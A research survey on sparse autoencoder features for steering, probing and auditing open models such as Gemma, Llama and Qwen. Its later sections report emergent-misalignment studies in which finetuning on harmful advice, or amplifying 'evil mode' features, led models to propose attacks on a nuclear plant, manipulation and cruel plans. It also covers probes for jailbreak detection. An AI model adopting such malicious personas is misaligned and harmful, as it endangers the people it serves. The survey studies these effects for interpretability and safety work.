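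Steering with a feature has no effect if the strength is too low and ruins the text if it is too high. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a layer 22 feature that promotes the word "hair". Given the prompt "She saw a", the model wrote about a woman in black clothes at low strength, and about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess", at the best strength. At high strength, it just repeated "hair".

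In Wu and colleagues' tests, stronger steering made replies less relevant to the user's instruction with every method. In later layers, it also kept increasing how much of the concept appeared in the replies, but in earlier layers the concept eventually faded as the strength increased.

The best steering strength differs between features, so finding it takes several trial runs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity of a feature's decoder direction to its neighbors partly predicts how much strength it needs. The rank correlation was at most 0.55 in absolute value, so measuring this similarity might narrow the search but can't replace it.

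### How AxBench tested the features

Wu and colleagues took 500 Neuronpedia explanations for each of four Gemma Scope SAEs, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had written most of them. They used each explanation as a concept and tested how well each method could detect it in text and steer the model toward it. They used the chat versions of both models, although the 2B SAEs were trained on the base model.

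For the **detection** task, GPT-4o mini wrote passages containing each concept. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The test used about 72 more, including some difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense. The score is AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

For the **steering** task, the model answered ten general instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. Five instructions determined the best strength, and the other five determined the score. GPT-4o mini rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

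score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples that use the same scoring. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered toward alcohol answered correctly and then warned against drinking too much. Its ratings were 2, 2 and 1, so it scored 1.5. A model steered toward China answered a question about visiting Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, so it scored 0.

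AxBench compared SAE features with several other methods:

- **Prompting** uses a prompt, written by GPT-4o mini, that tells the model to include the concept. For detection, a language model rates the text directly.
- **LoRA** and **LoReFT** are cheap forms of finetuning. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains small changes to the activations.
- **Difference-in-means** subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and uses the result as a direction.
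- A **linear probe** uses the direction that best separates the two kinds of text.
- **ReFT-r1**, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction to do both tasks.
- **SAE-A** ignores the explanations and picks the SAE feature that best separates the labeled training examples.

| Method | Detection, average | Steering, average | Steering, 2B layer 10 | 2B layer 20 | 9B layer 20 | 9B layer 31 |
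|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
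| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Full finetuning, which Wu and colleagues tried only on the 2B model and 20 concepts per layer, averaged 0.676.

Each reply scores either 0 or at least 1. Replies steered with SAE features averaged 0.165, so at most about one in six scored above 0. Difference-in-means did better, but not for every concept. It won 58.7% of comparisons with SAE features, counting ties as half a win. At detecting concepts, even a classifier that only counts words beat the SAE features, with a score of 0.914.

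The benchmark puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because a wrong explanation lowers only their scores. For example, one explainer described the feature from an earlier section that is active just before an 8 as "citation numbers". The other methods would train on text about citation numbers, or prompt the model for them, and could do well. The SAE method would push the model toward whatever the feature actually does and get a low score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the explanations accounts for at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

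### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A feature can be useless for steering even when its explanation is accurate. Arad and colleagues describe a layer 8 feature that is strongly active on the word "primary". When they amplified it to high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than writing about anything primary.

They call this an input feature, because it mostly tracks what the model has read. The "hair" feature is an output feature, because it changes what the model writes. To find output features, they amplify each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the model becomes more likely to produce one of the feature's top 20 logits. If p is the probability of the highest-ranked of those tokens, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary, then:

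P = (1 − r / V) p

output score = P after amplifying − P before

The "hair" feature scores 0.808 and the "primary" feature scores 0.000005. In a sample of 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, output scores were near zero in the first half of each model and much higher in the last third. Few features were both input and output features.

Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering task on the 9B chat model, leaving out features with output scores below 0.1. The average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, which they describe as nearly a threefold improvement over AxBench. Their scores without the filter were already 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

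The rest of the difference comes from the setup. Arad and colleagues used different instructions and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the replies. They also averaged each rating over five replies before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply first. Suppose one reply gets ratings of 2, 2 and 0, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Scored separately, both get 0. If the ratings are averaged first, they become 1, 2 and 1, and the score is 1.2. These differences make it hard to tell whether the filtered features caught up with ReFT-r1, as Arad and colleagues suggest.

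Filtering also removes concepts from the test. The remaining features may steer well, but they don't help someone who wants to steer with one of the removed concepts.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found more evidence that explanations are a poor guide to steering. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B. When they compared the SAEs in pairs, the one with better explanation scores was also better for steering about 65% of the time; chance would give 50%.

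They also tried another way of selecting features, based on how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no selection | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.171 |
| selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.255 | 0.292 |
| selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.289 | 0.399 |

These gains may be overstated, because Wang and colleagues tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. But both selection methods use only the output, and both worked better than using every feature.

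### Relabeling features with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the explanations themselves. In May 2026, they matched Gemma Scope features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They used 11 forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. Their method has four steps:

1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share is above a threshold, the feature predicts the tag.
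2. Score every pair of a feature and a tag by how well the predictions match the real tags, using the best threshold for that pair.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs for each forum.

The score in the second step is a variant of F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. For a tag on 1% of posts, Jørgensen and Hansen's settings count a false alarm about ten times as much as a miss. This favors features that are active on much of a post over those that respond to a passing mention.

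They steered the Gemma 2 9B chat model at layers 17 and 32, using 131k-wide SAEs with an L0 of about 10. These must be base-model SAEs, because Gemma Scope has no chat SAEs at those layers. They clamped each feature to 20 values from 100 to 575 and chose the best value for each. They did not use layer 17 or four of the forums to tune the method.

For several forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which got 0.602 and 0.580 on the same model. AxBench's SAE features got 0.191 and 0.140. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia explanations, and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's SAE scores. The improvement therefore doesn't come from clamping or more lenient judging.

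Prompting still performed best, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because a short tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than a typical Neuronpedia explanation. LoReFT's AxBench scores of 0.777 and 0.764 are also well above LoRA's. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

The judge may have underrated some replies. A feature labeled "cavalry" made the model write about a horse, and one labeled "spain" made it write a code comment in Spanish, but both replies got a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, some of the students' ratings were higher than GPT-4o mini's, but the trial showed no clear sign that the judge was biased toward one steering method.

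### Are the directions poor, or did AxBench pick the wrong ones?

Better explanations won't help if most SAE directions can't steer a model. But if AxBench mostly matched good directions with the wrong concepts, the public SAEs are more useful than its scores indicate.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that some features steer well. However, they kept at most 550 pairs per layer from an SAE with 131,072 features, which is at most 0.4% of its features. AxBench instead tested steering toward 500 given concepts per layer, whether or not the SAE had a good direction for them. Jørgensen and Hansen's results therefore don't show that a user with a particular concept in mind will find a feature that steers well toward it.

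Wrong explanations also seem to be only part of the problem. SAE-A, which picks features using labeled examples instead of explanations, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so its features did track the concepts. Yet the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe was also better at detecting concepts than at steering the model to produce them.

One of Jørgensen and Hansen's own checks comes closest to separating the two possibilities. They compared the features their method had selected with random features, using the original Neuronpedia explanations for both. The selected features steered better, even without the output score filter. Since the explanations came from the same source, at least part of the improvement must come from which features they chose, although features with clearer meanings may also have had better explanations.

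Researchers could measure the effect of the explanation alone by scoring the same steered replies against a feature's old and new labels. To test the SAE's directions, they could take concepts from an outside source, find the best feature for each by its effect on the output, and compare that feature with a trained direction at the same layer. The comparison would include concepts for which no feature works. If the trained directions still steered much better, the SAE's directions would be the problem.

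For now, the choice of feature seems to be a large part of the problem, probably a larger part than the wording of its explanation. A reasonable way to steer Gemma is to start in the last third of the model, find features whose top logits fit the concept, and test several of them on a few prompts.

### Gemma 3, Llama and groups of features

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (May 2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues, four of whom had also written AxBench, trained steering directions to make replies with a given concept more likely than replies without it. On AxBench, a single direction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.892, compared with 0.191 for SAE features. Adding one vector can therefore work well if the vector is right for the concept.

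The follow-up also covers Gemma 3, where prompting scored 1.486 on the 12B model and 1.547 on the 27B, compared with 1.230 and 1.269 for the trained directions. It has no SAE scores for Gemma 3, since Gemma Scope 2 came out seven months later.

Prompting did worse when the goal was to suppress a behavior and the user told the model to ignore its instructions. On the 27B model, the trained direction scored 0.734 in this test, and an instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.275. SAE features might have the same advantage, but the test didn't include them.

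Results for Llama are mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer the Llama 3.1 8B chat model well with Llama Scope, and they don't explain why. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more success in making the same model reason step by step. A difference-in-means direction raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.5% to 68.4%, and steering with an SAE feature did better still. This task differs from AxBench's because the model can already reason this way, and steering only has to trigger it.

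Steering with several features may work better than steering with one, because a wide SAE often splits a concept across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that ranking features by how well their activity matches a behavior often misses the most effective ones. It suggests also including features whose directions are similar to a linear probe's.

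*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) combined 100 Gemma Scope features to steer the Gemma 2 9B chat model. The combination beat a prompt in five of seven test conditions. No single SAE feature has done as well against prompting in AxBench. But the steering scores are the best from 17 strengths and two settings of another parameter, so steering had many more chances to do well than a single fixed prompt would have.

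## Do the released features help to detect, trace and audit model behaviour?

An ordinary classifier is usually better than one built from SAE features at detecting something specific, such as a harmful request. The features are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Researchers have used them to find flaws in datasets, trace how a model reached an answer, and identify directions that can make a helpful model malicious.

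### Sparse features against ordinary probes

An ordinary linear probe works on the raw activation, while an SAE probe works on a few feature values. If features match concepts, an SAE probe should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, especially from small or messy datasets.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They took Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activation at the last token of each text and encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE. They then kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those. For comparison, they applied five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, to the raw activation.

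The experiment tested whether adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods improves results. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score and counted only that method's test score. This rule kept them from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever one happened to do best on the test data.

With up to 1,024 training examples, someone choosing a probe for each task would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly. SAE probes also brought no average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When some training labels were deliberately wrong, plain logistic regression still did better on average than SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

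SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text. One task was to spot the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it doesn't activate on the French phrase. A reader couldn't tell this from the feature's explanation, "mentions of living rooms".

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes could still use only the last token. When the comparison included an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

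### Google DeepMind's test and its change of priority

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on a single safety task, detecting harmful requests to the Gemma 2 9B chat model. Some requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

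A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 SAE features was nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

Part of the problem is that the SAE discards relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions lost only 0.002 of AUROC on familiar test data but 0.048 on the new data. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" is too fuzzy for a few features to capture. The first explanation is plausible. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features, three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while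 explaining about 71% of the variance.

Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research less priority because of this test and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had over-invested in them, but they didn't consider them useless. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

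### Finding flaws in a dataset

The same project used SAE features to find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar differences before comparing the probes. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison understates what the features contributed.

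Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature in a 1M-wide SAE seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time.

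They later found the same errors with logistic regression. An ordinary probe can also reveal a misleading pattern if researchers run it on general text and read the passages with the highest scores. Public SAEs mainly save work, because Neuronpedia already shows the text that activates each feature. The SAEs can also help check a dataset meant for another model, since the flaws are in the data.

### Toxic text and unwanted Chinese

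The Qwen team is more optimistic about SAEs as everyday development tools. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features active on the reply and found a strong one for Chinese, feature 6159. Suppressing this feature while the model wrote removed the Chinese and kept the English answer.

The team also tried to fix the problem during finetuning by adding a penalty on language-specific features to the loss. To reduce endless repetition, it amplified repetition features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, since the model rarely produces them on its own.

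For toxicity, the team selected features associated with toxic text, classified text with a rule based on them, and applied features found in English to other languages. The "living room" feature shows why this transfer needs testing. Kantamneni and colleagues' results also suggest judging the classifier by how much it outperforms a linear probe trained on the same text. One repaired reply isn't enough to show how often suppressing feature 6159 works or what else it changes.

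### From a prompt to a circuit

A probe can show that an activation contains some information, but not how later layers use it. To study that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to one another and to the next token. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released an open-source version that can use Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. It works in six steps:

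1. Run a prompt and record which transcoder features are active in every layer. The part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to predict becomes an "error node".
2. Hold the attention patterns and normalization at their values for this prompt. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error nodes.
3. Start from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability, and calculate the contributions backwards through the model.
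4. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence.
5. Read the examples and explanations of the remaining features, and group those with similar roles.
6. Change the values of a group and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Neuronpedia runs this tool in the browser and labels the features with its stored explanations. Any inaccurate explanation becomes an inaccurate label in the graph, so the fifth step still requires reading examples.

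Hanna and colleagues' main example is a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph for Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas token activates a group of Texas features, which then contribute to "Austin". A similar prompt about Oakland activates California features. To test the graph, the researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 at the Dallas token and set the California features to ten times their original values, presumably those from the Oakland prompt:

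| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | below 3.6% | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The change to Sacramento is good evidence that these features can determine which state's capital the model names. But the intervention was far stronger than anything in normal use, so it doesn't show how much the answer usually depends on these features. In a joint review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also describe "shortcut" paths that lead from Dallas to Austin without the intermediate step of Texas.

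This example used cross-layer transcoders that Hanna and colleagues had trained themselves. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* has a graph for the Dallas prompt that uses Gemma Scope's 16k-wide transcoders. Hanna and colleagues used the Gemma Scope transcoders to test the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". Gemma normally continued it with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics".

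### What an attribution graph leaves out

Error nodes have no explanation, so a graph that depends heavily on them explains little. Two scores measure this dependence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and runs through features, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit to nodes that get only some of their input from errors.

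Suppose 80% of the input to "Austin" comes from a Texas feature and 20% from an error node. Half of the Texas feature's own input comes from the Dallas token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For completeness, each node's share of non-error input counts in proportion to the node's influence on the output:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 67%

Lindsey and colleagues report that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important parts of a circuit. In tests on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders had better replacement scores than single-layer transcoders. Adding skip connections improved reconstruction but usually lowered the replacement score, although it seemed to help somewhat on a small Llama model. Google DeepMind recommends skip connections for Gemma 3, so users tracing circuits in that model may want to compare replacement scores with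 and without them.

Even a graph with a high score can't show why the model attended to "Dallas", because the method holds attention fixed. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can miss the general method that a model uses. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of addition. Other research found that models represent numbers along a helix, but attribution graphs showed separate features for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a lookup table.

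### Looking for a malicious persona

Finetuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, used SAEs to find "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o that contribute to it. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) partly replicated the result in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

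The researchers finetuned each model on bad medical advice and took the difference between its average activations and the original model's at the last token before the reply. This gave a direction for what had changed. They kept the 200 features, out of 131,072, whose decoder directions were most similar to it. Claude described these features and rated their relevance to misalignment, and the researchers measured how steering with each one changed the model's answers to 32 multiple-choice questions. After reading the results, they chose ten features per model, at layer 11 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen.

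Steering with some of these features strongly changed the models' answers. Llama's feature 87027 is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to act evil. When offered a wish with this feature amplified, the model asked for an attack on a nuclear power plant. With a feature for psychological manipulation amplified, it planned to isolate anyone who disobeyed it. Qwen described enjoying people's suffering when a feature for cruelty was amplified. Removing all ten features at one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers from the finetuned models, though not to zero.

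Each feature matches only a small part of the overall change. The highest cosine similarity among Llama's ten features was 0.134, so that feature's direction alone accounts for about 1.8% of the change's squared length. The match is still very unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in a space with this many dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

Many of the features also became stronger after finetuning on good medical advice, though less so, so a rise in one of them does not prove that the training was harmful. When the researchers repeated the finetuning with three random seeds, all ten of Llama's features were in the top 200 each time, compared with five of Qwen's ten.

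### An audit with Gemma Scope 2

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the search to Gemma and added a better control. They compared a model finetuned on subtly harmful advice with one finetuned on good advice in the same field, so changes due to the field should largely cancel out. They shortlisted the features that had grown most and chose candidates by hand, using Neuronpedia's explanations where available.

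The table shows the highest share of misaligned answers from steering with one feature and the highest share from finetuning. For steering, it includes only strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

| Chat model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Best feature | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
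| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 24.6% |

The strongest feature, 16410 in Gemma 3, activates on attempts to unlock an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. When the researchers amplified it, the model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans. The scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best features and amplification strengths using the same eight questions that produced the scores.

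As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen with 50 random features from each model's shortlist. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. The explanations therefore helped to narrow the search, even though only 20% of the chosen features worked. Three of the four effective Llama features had also appeared in Arditi and Chen's study, which was easy to see because both teams used the same public SAE.

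The main SAE for Gemma 3 was the one that did badly in Meng and colleagues' manual check, so this audit probably missed some relevant features because their explanations were poor. Steering directly tested the features that the audit did find, so those results don't depend on the explanations being right.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activates the effective features, and found many descriptions of villains and domination. Finetuning on this human-written text did not reliably make the models misaligned. Finetuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents made up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents with the same training settings. The documents suggest what kind of text may have shaped a feature, but they don't prove where the feature came from.

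### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such features respond to the reasoning itself or only to words that often accompany it, such as "wait".

They selected the 100 features that best distinguished the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of each feature's strongest trigger words into ordinary text. The table shows how many of the 100 features became more active in the main tests:

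| Model and layer | Features from mathematics solutions | Features from general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 90 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 90 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 89 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | 79 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 45 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 27 | 75 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 77 | 59 |

These counts include small effects, and each feature's result is its strongest across several ways of inserting the words. The range for large effects alone is 23 to 66.

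For each of 248 remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what activates it and wrote counterexamples. These included texts that contain no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also made the final judgment. Reasoning may also be spread across many features, which this test wouldn't detect.

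Ma and colleagues suggest this may happen because a word such as "wait" can add the same direction to the activation every time, while the reasoning around it varies. Suppose the word contributes 1 along one direction and the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 others, so the two parts have the same length. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, the best sparse code subtracts 0.2 from each value, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than 0.2. The word's value becomes 0.8, and all 100 reasoning values become zero.

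In a small steering test on Gemma 3 12B, none of the top three features improved accuracy on difficult mathematics or science questions. One of them cut accuracy on the science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, although Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal.

### Checks before relying on a feature

These studies suggest four checks:

1. Read the feature's examples as well as its explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its machine-written explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching explanations for "Italy" would have missed it.
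2. Test it on new text. Paraphrase or translate passages that activate the feature, and put its trigger words into unrelated passages.
3. Raise and lower the feature's value, and do the same with random features from the same shortlist. Both directions matter, because the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably reduce it when Vetter and colleagues suppressed them.
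4. Compare it with a simple baseline that has the same information. If the SAE method can use every token, the linear probe should be able to as well. For steering, a good baseline is a difference-in-means direction, which doesn't require an SAE.
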